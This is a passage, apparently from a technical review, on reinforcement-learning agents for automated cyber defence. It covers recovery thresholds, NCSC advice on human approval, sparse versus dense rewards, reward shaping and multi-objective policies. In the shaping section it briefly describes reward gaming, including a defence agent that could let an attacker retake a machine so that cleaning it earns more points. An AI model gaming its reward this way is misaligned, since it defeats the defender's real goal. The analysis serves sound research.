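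The estimate can change quickly. In the tests, each healthy node has a 10% chance of compromise per step. If the controller starts with an estimate of 10% and receives a level of alerts that is three times as likely during an intrusion, its estimate rises to 25%. If it waits and receives the same level again, the estimate reaches about 59%, allowing for the chance of a new intrusion in between, and the controller would recover the node even at the 50% threshold.

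The model can also force each node to recover after a fixed number of steps. This rules out a controller that never repairs anything, whatever the costs are set to. As a forced recovery approaches, the threshold for recovering the node early rises, since it will soon be clean anyway.

The central controller has a different problem. More nodes make the service more reliable but cost more to run. It minimises the average number of healthy nodes s, subject to a floor on the share of time in which at least f + 1 nodes are healthy. With a multiplier, the cost of each step becomes

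s + λ × [s < f + 1]

The bracket is 1 when too few nodes are healthy and 0 otherwise, so the multiplier λ is the penalty for a shortfall, measured in nodes. If λ is 50, a step with too few healthy nodes is penalised as much as running 50 extra nodes for that step. Adding one node is then worthwhile if it reduces the share of time below the requirement by more than 2 percentage points.

Here too, the best policy adds a node when the number of healthy ones falls below a threshold. If one threshold just misses the availability floor and another exceeds it, the optimal policy chooses between them at random, in the proportion that just meets the floor. Hammar and Stadler compute the policy directly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, in under two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 nodes.

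They tested TOLERANCE on real servers against ten types of scripted intrusion, with an availability floor of 90%. The table gives the share of time that the service had no more failures than it could tolerate, in runs that began with three nodes.

| Strategy | Forced recovery every 15 steps | Every 25 steps | No forced recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Scheduled recovery only | 97% | 93% | 8% |
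| Scheduled recovery, plus new nodes after many alerts | 95% | 94% | 9% |
| No recovery or new nodes | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The gap between 99% and 8% is so large because the 8% comes from never repairing anything while each node faces a 10% chance of compromise every minute. Scheduled recovery every 15 steps is a fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 2 percentage points, or 1 point with nine nodes. TOLERANCE has a clearer advantage in speed. With three nodes, it began recovery an average of 1.4 steps after a compromise, compared with 6.1 for the 15-step schedule. It also recovered nodes more often, in 9% of steps compared with 6.5%.

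Excessive repairs don't directly reduce the availability figure, which counts compromised and crashed nodes but not healthy ones taken out of service for rebuilding. The node's recovery cost and the limit of k simultaneous recoveries have to prevent them instead. The software enforces that limit outside the optimisation, much like an action mask.

Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker could trigger large numbers of false alerts so that the controllers rebuild healthy nodes. This could disrupt the service without the attacker breaking into anything. The limit on simultaneous recoveries would stop all the nodes going down at once, but needless repairs could still delay the recovery of a compromised node.

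The study also suggests that reinforcement learning isn't always the best tool. Without forced recoveries, a policy trained with PPO had an average cost of 0.21 after 29 minutes of computing, while searching directly for the best threshold gave 0.16 in 12 minutes. The direct search worked because the problem has a simple structure. But most organisations have machines that can't stand in for one another. If the agent takes the only payroll server offline, for example, a spare web server can't replace it.

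### Human approval and live systems

Requiring a person to approve risky actions is the remedy closest to current official advice in Britain. In September 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. His advice covers AI agents in general, including those built on language models.

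In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument from Chismon that closely matches the problem of reward design. An attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender often has no equivalent signal. Defensive actions also affect the live systems they are meant to protect. A patch can take down remote access, and a firewall rule can break a business process. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same.

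The NCSC proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, an agent might be allowed to disconnect a spare laptop without human approval, since this affects one person and is easy to undo. Disconnecting the main gateway affects everyone and has less predictable consequences. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* says that the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person without changing a system. Joint guidance from the NCSC and its international partners, summarised by New Business, recommends starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks.

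However, approval takes time. TOLERANCE's average delay of 1.4 steps is less than a minute and a half. If someone took ten minutes to approve each recovery, the system would respond more slowly than the fixed 15-step schedule. An organisation could limit this delay by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or affect many users. It would still need enough staff to examine each request, because people who receive hundreds a day will start approving them without looking. Penalising unnecessary requests during training could help, but too high a penalty would again produce an agent that does nothing.

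The NCSC wants agents to do more eventually. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the shield requires AI reliable enough for system owners to authorise significant changes in real time. But Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports that other NCSC guidance advises against deploying an agent whose actions the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain.

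According to ITPro, Chismon regards proving that a supposedly low-risk action is safe enough to count as low risk as an open research problem. His examples include using AI to analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, and examining a program to establish every network call it could make. With that information, a designer could check whether a firewall block would cut off legitimate users before letting an agent apply it.

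## Detailed and simple reward functions compared in training

A designer who adds a penalty for each unwanted behaviour ends up with a dense reward, which scores many states and actions at every step. A sparse reward scores only a few outcomes, such as a network with no intruder. Most cyber gyms use dense rewards, but in experiments published in 2026, Bates and colleagues found that sparse rewards usually produced better defenders.

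This result may have occurred because the dense reward functions rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because they rewarded the right behaviour in a way that made it hard to learn. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which changes to a reward function alter the best policy.

### Rewards with the same best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If one policy loses 20 points and another loses 30, they lose 200 and 300 after multiplication by ten, and the first is still better. The multiplier must apply to every term, because increasing only the restore penalty penalises repairs more heavily relative to compromises.

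Adding the same amount to every step's reward is also harmless if all episodes have the same length. CAGE 2 makes this kind of change to correct for User0, the machine that red can never lose. But if the agent can end an episode early, the added amount changes its incentive to do so.

Designers often want to reward progress as well, which is riskier. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned points for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles. A defence agent that earned a point for every machine it cleaned could similarly let the attacker retake a machine, then clean it again for another point.

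Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to close this loophole. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Suppose the potential is minus the number of compromised machines and γ is 0.99. When red takes a machine in a clean network, the agent loses 0.99 points. If it cleans the machine on the next step, it gains 1 point, which discounting reduces to 0.99. The cycle earns nothing.

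The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of T steps, where the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't influence the first state, so if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the agent can't influence the total added reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping then shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classic guarantee assumes the potential stays fixed during training.

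Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for cyber defence, where the defender doesn't see the true state. The cancellation works for any number calculated from the agent's observations, so it doesn't require full visibility, but finding a potential that helps is harder.

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, tried this in CAGE 2 and in CAGE 1, which has a similar network but fewer actions. Their potential fell when the agent saw signs of a more serious compromise, or of a compromise on a more important machine. They tested three strengths of shaping, and the table gives the best. It also includes their own method, which adds at most 0.01 points when the agent responds to a new compromise as a language model advised. All scores are averages for 100-step episodes after 300,000 training steps.

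| Challenge and attacker | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Potential-based shaping helped in only one of the four settings. The advice bonus did better in all four, although it lacks shaping's guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged. The bonus could add at most 1 point per episode, so it had little room to distort the agent's priorities. Martinez and colleagues tested each agent on only 20 episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

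### Why equivalent rewards can train different agents

The theory concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, showed how much the size of the penalties can matter. They retrained the winning CAGE 2 agent 15 times with each altered set of penalties, then scored every agent using the original penalties. The table gives the average scores over 100 steps.

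| Penalties during training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 1 and 10 | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All divided by ten | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All multiplied by ten | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Only the larger ones multiplied by ten: 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.68 | −42.21 |

Dividing every penalty by ten can't change the best policy. Against B-line, it slowed the agents' learning but made no difference to the final score. Against Meander, it more than doubled the points the agents lost. Bates and colleagues suggested that such small penalties gave the agent too weak a signal. The penalties in the last row can change the best policy, because they change the relative importance of the machines.

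In the same study, replacing each reward of zero with a small positive one had little effect on the scores. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't predict, made the scores slightly worse.

The 2026 experiments by Bates and colleagues showed that subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can disrupt training, though the change looks harmless. PPO, the usual algorithm, trains a forecast of future reward alongside the policy, and this forecast starts near zero. If the agent earns 1 point per step for a clean network and nothing otherwise, the correct forecast for a network that stays compromised is also zero. If the designer subtracts 1 point from every step, the correct forecast becomes −1 / (1 − γ), or −100 at a discount factor γ of 0.99, and the early forecasts are badly wrong.

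In the standard software, the forecast and the policy share a limit on how much they can change in one update. Large forecast errors use up most of that limit, so the policy hardly improves. When Bates and colleagues separated the forecast from the policy and adjusted the training settings, most of the shifts they tried made little difference.

### Five rewards in two gyms

For their main comparison, Bates and colleagues trained agents on five reward functions, from very sparse to very detailed.

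| Reward | In Yawning Titan, per step | In CAGE 2, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network ("sparse positive") | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and red is still in the users' subnet |
| Total defeat ("sparse negative") | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if red carries out Impact |
| Both ("sparse positive-negative") | +1 and −1 as above | +1 and −1 as above |
| Per node ("dense negative") | −1 for each compromised node | Not tested |
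| Detailed ("complex dense negative") | −1 for each compromised node, plus charges for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The experiments ran in Yawning Titan on a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes, with the attacker entering at a fixed point. The attacker (red) attacked on 90% of steps and always succeeded. The defender (blue) could scan and restore, and in half the experiments could also place decoys. Red moved first in some experiments and blue in others. In a third group the order alternated, so red sometimes moved twice before blue could respond.

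For CAGE 2, they used MiniCAGE, the corrected and faster version, with the B-line attacker. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They used PPO with its default settings, then repeated experiments in both gyms with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues count the compromised nodes after each side's move and score the step by the larger number. They call this the ground-truth score, and lower is better. Counting only at the end of each step would miss an intrusion if red took a node and blue restored it within the same step. When red moves first, the best possible average is 0.9, because red takes a node on 90% of steps whatever blue does. When blue moves first and has decoys, a perfect defence scores zero.

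The table gives the average score and the average over the worst 5% of results, for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures cover agents with decoys, across all network sizes and orders of play.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
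| Detailed | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Per node | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Total defeat | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards given for a clean network clearly did best, and the gap was largest on big networks. With 50 nodes, decoys and red moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these rewards reached the optimum of 0.9. No agent trained on the dense rewards did, and the averages were 12.53 for the per-node reward and 10.05 for the detailed one. When red and blue alternated, even the best reward left an average of 18 of the 50 nodes compromised.

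The published breakdown by network size gives the detailed reward an average of 8.73 compromised nodes in a network of only five, which must be wrong. To match the overall average of 6.21, the figure would have to be about 1.65, so the error is probably in the breakdown and not in the main result.

The advantage in MiniCAGE was much smaller. The clean-network reward lowered the average from 1.41 compromised nodes to 1.29, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. If the score includes User0, the average for the other machines fell from 0.41 to 0.29, a larger proportional reduction. Even so, the results don't support the claim in the lay summary by Bates and colleagues that the advantage grows with the realism of the environment as well as its size.

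### Where the dense rewards won

Bates and colleagues report that one of the two clean-network rewards produced the best agents in every Yawning Titan configuration with both algorithms, but their appendices contain exceptions. On 50 nodes, with blue moving first and no decoys, PPO agents trained on the per-node reward averaged 8.30 compromised nodes, compared with 12.68 for the clean-network reward and 14.31 for the combined one. The per-node reward also did best with DQN when there were decoys and blue moved first, at 0.77 compared with 1.25 for the better sparse reward.

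Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) had identified the cause of the PPO exception in *Less is more?*, a smaller study with three rewards. If blue moves first and has no decoys, red gets the last move, so the network can be clean at the end of a step only if red was idle, which happens one time in ten. The agent then receives the clean-network reward too rarely to learn much from it. In that study, the per-node reward was already ahead on 10-node networks, by 1.76 to 3.91.

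Adding decoys mostly removed this problem, because blue could then prevent an attack. Whether a sparse reward works therefore depends partly on what actions the agent has.

### Why a penalty for total defeat fails

The total-defeat reward did worst in both gyms. In Yawning Titan, it works like a bonus for keeping at least one host, so the agent has no reason to protect more than one node. With red moving first and decoys available, agents trained on this reward almost entirely avoided its penalty, averaging 0.0 points per episode to one decimal place, while red held an average of 9.3 nodes.

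The failure in MiniCAGE was different. The reward penalised only Impact, a sensible thing to prevent, but red still carried out Impact 4.93 times per episode, compared with 0.03 against agents trained on the detailed reward. A defender that loses points only at the end of an attack has to work out which of its many earlier decisions allowed the attack to succeed. As it improves, Impacts become rarer, so it gets even less information.

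A reward for a clean network avoids this problem in most settings. The agent starts each episode in or near the state that earns the reward and stops receiving it as soon as red compromises the network, so an agent that defends better receives the reward more often.

### Fewer compromised servers but more Impacts

The ground-truth score gives every machine the same weight, so it hides a large difference between the MiniCAGE agents. The table gives the average number of events per episode.

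| Event | Clean-network reward | Detailed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red gains root on a user's machine | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Red gains root on an enterprise server | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Red gains root on the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Red carries out Impact | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Blue restores a user's machine | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Blue restores an enterprise server | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Blue restores the operational server | 0.38 | 11.91 |

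Agents trained on the clean-network reward confined red to the users' machines, while those trained on the detailed reward repeatedly let it reach the servers before removing it. Confining red to the users' machines is far better for an organisation worried about stolen data.

The clean-network agents may not suit a factory that can't tolerate an interruption, because they allowed about nine times as many Impacts. Their worst 5% of results were also worse, at 3.11 compromised nodes compared with 2.02, which contradicts the general claim that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. In an appendix, Bates and colleagues acknowledge the higher risk of Impact and suggest that further tuning might reduce it.

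The reward may also contribute. During an Impact, the agent misses 1 point per step, the same as when red holds a single laptop. Agents trained on the combined reward, which adds a penalty for Impact, allowed 2.56 Impacts per episode, more than those trained without the penalty. The penalty gives agents no incentive to allow Impacts, so it is more likely that some of them trained badly.

Bates and colleagues also conclude that agents trained on sparse rewards use restore sparingly even when it carries no penalty. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the clean-network reward restored machines 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for those trained on the detailed reward, but that was still two steps out of three. In Yawning Titan, with red moving first and decoys available, agents trained on either clean-network reward restored a node on all 100 steps, more often than those trained on the detailed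 reward. Red was idle on about ten of those steps, so the restores on those steps served no purpose.

Those extra restores don't affect the ground-truth score, which counts compromised nodes and doesn't account for users. Neither gym's comparison measured how much legitimate work the agents interrupted. The results therefore show which rewards kept red out, but not which produced the best balance between security and service.

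### A badly chosen objective or a failure to learn it

In Yawning Titan, the dense rewards mostly gave the highest totals to the right behaviour. When red moves first, an agent can restore the newly compromised node at every step and finish each step with a clean network. This policy earns zero under the per-node reward, which is the highest possible total. The clean-network agents learned it, but the per-node agents did not.

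The same is nearly true of the detailed reward, which deducts half a point for a restore, so restoring at every step would lose 0.5 points per step. On 50 nodes, agents trained with the detailed reward had an average of 10.05 nodes compromised. Red can add only one node per step, so these agents must have been losing about 9 points per step or more, which is very poor by the standard of their own reward.

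Sparseness may not be the only reason the other agents learned more easily. The clean-network reward is at most 1 point per step, while the per-node penalty can reach 50, and the 2023 experiments showed that size alone can affect training. Bates and colleagues added constants to the reward to test whether its sign mattered, and found that the sign did not explain the gap. They did not test a dense reward scaled down to the size of the sparse one. Symes Thompson and colleagues used a share-based reward of this kind, and their agents kept 20-node networks almost clean. Those agents had a different design and the set-up may not be comparable, but the result suggests that scaling is worth testing.

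The table estimates how well each MiniCAGE agent did by the standard CAGE 2 reward. The estimates are calculated by multiplying the event counts by the CAGE 2 penalties, assuming that red keeps a machine for one step each time it gains root. The last two rows give the losses Bates and colleagues report, converted from points per step to points per 100-step episode.

| Points lost per episode | Clean-network reward | Detailed reward |
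|---|---|---|
| Restores, at 1 point | 66.3 | 85.6 |
| Servers with root access, at 1 point | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| Users' machines with root access, at 0.1 points | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Impacts, at 10 points | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Total from the counts | 72.8 | 116.2 |
| Reported mean | 137 | 99 |
| Reported median | 97 | 109 |

The counts make the clean-network agents look much better, but the reported means favour the detailed agents. Some of the difference may come from how long red kept each machine, which the counts don't show. For the clean-network agents, each server would have had to stay compromised for about 40 steps to account for all of it. The reported mean is also much worse than the median, which suggests that a few very bad results pulled it down. The counts therefore don't show which agents did better under the CAGE 2 penalties.

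A comparison with other work is more informative. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, an agent that estimated the network's hidden state lost 12.82 points per episode against the same attacker, and the CAGE 2 winner lost 13.76. The winner lost 15.99 when Bates and colleagues retrained it in 2023 on a corrected simulator. Even Martinez and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent lost only 21.5.

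The agents trained with the detailed reward lost 99 points, about as much as an agent would lose by restoring a machine on every step. An agent that loses 16 points in total can't have restored more than 16 times, so the detailed agents, which restored 86 times per episode, had failed to optimise the CAGE 2 reward. Differences between simulators could account for part of the gap, but probably not for more than 75 points.

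This also affects Bates and colleagues' criticism of the CAGE 2 reward. They object that it gives the operational server the same penalty as any enterprise server, although red is much closer to Impact once it holds the operational one. They also argue that the restore penalty discourages agents from cleaning users' machines, where the attack starts. They wonder whether the best policy is to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep red busy there. The tuned agents' scores rule that out, at least against B-line, because a sacrificed server loses 1 point per step, whereas these agents lost about 13 to 16 points in 100 steps.

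In the MiniCAGE experiment, with default training settings, a simple reward kept red off the servers better than a detailed reward that the agents never learned to maximise. This is useful to anyone with limited time for tuning, but someone who can train an agent as well as the CAGE 2 winner has less reason to abandon the detailed reward. The penalties may still be badly chosen for a real organisation, though the experiment doesn't show this.

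### The advice to simplify

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, provided that the agent earns them for success and can succeed often enough. They don't claim that sparse rewards are always better, and they note that their simulators leave out much of a real network's complexity, that real attackers adapt and don't take turns, and that other algorithms or dense rewards might give different results.

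They also point out that sparse rewards work partly because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. An agent brought in halfway through an attack would start without the reward and might have to clean dozens of machines before earning any. A per-node penalty would instead give it credit for each machine it cleaned.

In the guidelines from the November 2025 workshop, Hicks and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the reward to a few outcomes that match the defender's goal and that the agent can realistically reach. They warn that detailed rewards can build in arbitrary trade-offs, but also that a reward can be too sparse for the agent to explore effectively. One remedy they suggest is to start training on a small network and gradually enlarge it. Hicks and Bates worked on both the guidelines and the experiments, so the guidelines do not independently confirm the results.

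Some researchers are trying to make detailed rewards easier to design instead. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of the simulated network and had it propose rewards for different types of attacker and defender. They report that these rewards can produce effective defences. This saves experts work, but someone still has to check that the penalties match what the organisation wants.

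A simple reward can also leave out something essential. The clean-network reward has no term for legitimate users, so it would not deter an agent that could isolate machines from shutting down the whole network. A designer could instead give 1 point only when no machine is compromised and every required service is running. This reward would still be sparse, and the designer would not have to decide how many failed requests are as bad as one infected laptop. But the agent would lose the same point for a brief outage of one minor service as for the loss of the whole network, and on a busy network it might rarely earn the point.

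## Whose priorities set the weights

Suppose a suspicious login appears on a records server. Disconnecting the server for an hour would stop a possible theft, but nobody could use the records during that time. The break-even rule for repairs applies here too, so disconnecting is worthwhile when p is above D / L, where p is the probability that the theft is real, L is the harm from a leak and D is the harm from an hour's downtime.

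A hospital might consider a leak as bad as four hours without its records, and a bank might consider it as bad as 40 hours. The hospital should then disconnect the server when p is above 25%, and the bank when it is above 2.5%. If p is 10%, the bank should disconnect and the hospital should leave the server running. Better detection would make p more accurate, and better training would make the agents follow the rule more closely, but L and D would still depend on what each organisation is willing to lose.

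The ratio also varies within an organisation. A hospital's research database may hold sensitive data that nobody needs urgently, while its prescription system can't be down for even ten minutes. On a military network the ratio can change within a day, which CAGE 4 represents with mission phases.

### Figures from continuity planning

Many organisations already estimate some of these losses for other reasons. In a business impact analysis, an organisation lists its activities, the systems they depend on, and the harm an outage would do after an hour, a day or a week. It uses this analysis to set a recovery-time objective for each system, which is the longest it plans to let an outage last. It also sets a recovery-point objective, which is the maximum amount of recent work it is prepared to lose.

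These figures are a reasonable starting point for the service-loss weights. If an hour without the booking system costs £6,000 and the simulator's steps last 30 seconds, the penalty is £50 per step. The recovery-point objective helps to estimate the cost of the work lost in a restore.

A single rate per hour is often wrong, though. Suppose an outage costs £1,000 an hour for the first four hours, while staff manage on paper, and £10,000 an hour after that. An eight-hour outage costs £44,000, or £5,500 an hour on average. A reward that used this average would penalise a five-minute restart at 5.5 times its actual cost, and the later hours at just over half of theirs. The designer could instead raise the penalty after four hours, provided the agent can observe how long the system has been down.

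The analysis is less useful for compromise because it measures outages. The harm from stolen data depends on what the thief took and does with it, and may not appear for years. Many analyses also rate losses only as high, medium or low. Whoever turns "high" into a number has to make the judgement that the rating left open, and no conversion into pounds settles how a delayed operation compares with a fine.

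### Eleven policies for one network

If an organisation can't state its weights in advance, designers can train several policies and let it choose among them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) did this with two objectives, defence and user access. It used a larger version of the CAGE 2 network, with nine user machines instead of five and six enterprise servers instead of three, because agents scored almost perfectly on the original. Episodes lasted 512 steps, with Meander as the attacker.

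The defence return is the ordinary CAGE 2 reward, including its charge for restoring a machine. For user access, the agent earns a point for each port that a simulated user can reach on randomly chosen machines. (A port is a numbered channel through which a machine offers a service.)

The access measure is crude. The defender can start extra services, which open more ports, and restoring a machine closes them again. In CAGE 2 these extra services are decoys that no user needs, so the agent probably earned some of its access points from them. The two objectives also overlap because the defence return includes the penalty for restoring a machine, so raising the defence weight also penalises one kind of disruption more heavily.

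O'Driscoll and colleagues trained the agents with a version of PPO that estimates each objective separately before combining them with fixed weights. They trained one policy for each of eleven weightings, at about four hours per policy, and evaluated each for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the averages, assuming the published list is in order of weighting, as the written description suggests. The last column is calculated from those averages.

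| Defence weight in training | Defence return | User access | Defence weights at which it is the best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4,576.6 | 5,497.8 | 0 to 0.03 |
| 0.1 | −2,731.1 | 5,448.6 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| 0.2 | −2,153.1 | 5,262.2 | Never |
| 0.3 | −1,753.6 | 5,180.6 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| 0.4 | −1,159.4 | 4,817.1 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −872.7 | 3,661.6 | Never |
| 0.6 | −780.8 | 3,217.9 | Never |
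| 0.7 | −740.6 | 3,534.6 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 0.8 | −716.1 | 2,698.5 | Never |
| 0.9 | −733.4 | 2,488.3 | Never |
| 1 | −686.8 | 2,360.1 | 0.96 to 1 |

Training only on defence and ignoring defence both look unattractive. The policy trained at a weight of 0.4 loses 473 more defence points than the one trained only on defence, but it doubles user access. Dropping defence adds only another 681 accesses and loses a further 3,417 defence points, because the attacker can then run commands on the operational server.

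A policy isn't always the best one for the weights it was trained with. At equal weights, the policy trained at 0.4 scores 1,829 and the one trained at 0.5 scores 1,394. Only five of the eleven policies are the best at their own weighting. Chance, incomplete training or the discounting used in training could explain this. An organisation that knows its weights should therefore use them to score every policy, instead of picking the one trained with those weights.

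### How the thresholds depend on units

Suppose the organisation had only three of these policies to choose from: the one trained on access alone, the one trained at 0.4 and the one trained on defence alone. With a defence weight of w and an access weight of 1 − w, each policy's score is

w × defence return + (1 − w) × user access

The middle policy beats the access-only policy when w × 3,417.2 > (1 − w) × 680.7, which is true when w is above about 0.17. It beats the defence-only policy when (1 − w) × 2,457.0 > w × 472.6, which is true when w is below about 0.84.

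The wide range that makes the middle policy look like a safe choice for almost anyone depends on the unit used to count ports. If the researchers had counted ports in tens, every access figure would be a tenth as large, and the thresholds for the same three policies would be 0.02 and 0.34. Equal weights would then select the defence-only policy, even though the network and agents would be the same. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an organisation cares equally about both objectives.

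An exchange rate is easier to interpret. Among these three policies, the middle one is best if one defence point is worth between 0.2 and 5.2 port accesses. With all eleven policies available, the range narrows to 0.6 to 3.1. Since a defence point is one step of root access to a server, a manager could at least discuss how many successful connections such a step is worth.

### Policies that linear weights miss

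Nine of the eleven policies lie on the Pareto front of this set. The policies trained at 0.6 and 0.9 don't, because another policy beats each of them on both objectives.

Three of the nine, trained at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, are not the best under any linear weighting. On a graph of the two objectives, choosing by linear weights is like sliding a straight ruler in from the top right, at a slope set by the weights, until it touches a point. If part of the front curves inward, the ruler touches the points on either side of the curve and never reaches the ones inside it.

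This matters to an organisation with a limit in mind instead of an exchange rate. Suppose it won't accept an average defence return below −900. The policy trained at 0.5 then offers the most access, at 3,662, but linear weights can't select it. Within the limit, the best policy they can select is the one trained at 0.7, with 3,535. Using the policy trained at 0.4 in 32% of episodes and the one trained at 0.7 in the rest would match the average defence return of the policy trained at 0.5 and raise average access to about 3,939. But in nearly a third of episodes the organisation would be using a policy with an average defence return of −1,159.

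Chebyshev weighting can select points inside a dent. It multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best value on each objective by that objective's weight, and the larger result is the policy's score. The lowest score is best. With a defence weight of 0.85, the policy trained at 0.5 has weighted shortfalls of 158 on defence and 275 on access, so its score is 275, the lowest of the eleven. When O'Driscoll and colleagues trained agents with this method, some did slightly better than with linear weights, but more of them clustered at the extremes.

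### One network for every weighting

Training a separate policy for each weighting soon takes too long. With three objectives, steps of 0.1 give 66 weightings, or 11 days of training at four hours each. A Pareto-conditioned network is meant to cover all the weightings with a single network that takes the desired returns as an input. An operator might request −1,159 on defence and 4,817 on access, and the network outputs actions like those that produced such returns in training.

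O'Driscoll and colleagues trained a single policy for 48 hours, slightly longer than the eleven separate policies took together. They then gave it the average returns of each separate policy as targets. It usually produced much the same returns whatever the target, and the results varied widely between episodes.

They think randomness was the likely cause. The method keeps the training episodes with the best returns as examples to learn from. If two episodes contain identical actions but the simulated users in one happen to try machines with more open ports, the method treats the luckier episode as an example of a better strategy. Random attackers cause the same error.

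### Changing priorities during an incident

With separate policies, an operator can respond to a change in priorities by switching policies. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this halfway through an episode, switching between the defence-only and access-only policies in both directions. The agent's actions and both returns changed noticeably. They show only example runs, so it isn't clear how much switching reduces performance. A defence policy that takes over at step 256 has to deal with every intruder that got in under the access policy, although it learned from episodes that began with a nearly clean network.

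*DeepStage* (2026) builds the change into the reward instead. Its reward has the form

reward = s × security gain − c × action cost

where the weights s and c depend on the stage of the attack. As the attacker approaches data theft, s rises and c falls, so the agent has more reason to use disruptive actions. If s doubles and c halves, a quarter of the security gain is enough to justify the same disruption.

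Rewarding the agent twice as much for blocking an attack late as for blocking it early, with half the penalty, could encourage it to wait. An agent that is confident of succeeding later would score best by letting the attack develop. Penalising the agent for the attacker's progress at each stage would avoid this, because the agent would lose points while it waited.

### Steering a trained agent

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust its choices while it runs. They add an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server to CAGE 2. Their confidentiality objective covers the authentication and database servers, integrity covers the authentication and front-end servers, and availability covers all three. They deliberately leave these servers out of the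 reward, so an ordinary PPO agent has no incentive to protect them.

At each step, the probability of an action a is

π(a) = (1 − α) × π_RL(a) + α × π_align(a)

Here π_RL is the trained policy, and π_align is a second policy that favours actions that help the chosen objective. The second policy needs no training. It scores every action, measures the distance d between that score and the best possible score, and gives the action a probability proportional to e^(−d). If the trained policy would never restore the database server and the second policy would do so with 90% probability, the combined probability at α = 0.5 is 45%.

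In the adaptive version, α is 1 when the agent observes that the attacker has hit one of the relevant servers, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore reacts only after an attack has succeeded.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained other agents with a bonus for each helpful action, for comparison. The table shows the results against an attacker that explores the network and targets the three servers. Each cell gives the ordinary CAGE 2 reward, then the "resilience drop", which measures the harm to the three servers. Rewards closer to zero and lower drops are better. Episodes are longer on larger networks, so the rewards are comparable only within a row.

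| Hosts | Monitoring only | Original agent | Adaptive, confidentiality | Adaptive, availability | Trained with availability bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3,199 / 0.61 | −588 / 0.61 | −970 / 0.28 | −1,842 / 0.08 | −1,146 / 0.01 |
| 31 | −5,483 / 0.59 | −1,054 / 0.60 | −1,975 / 0.30 | −5,353 / 0.08 | −2,513 / 0.02 |
| 46 | −8,343 / 0.56 | −2,102 / 0.59 | −3,264 / 0.31 | −11,206 / 0.08 | −2,974 / 0.48 |
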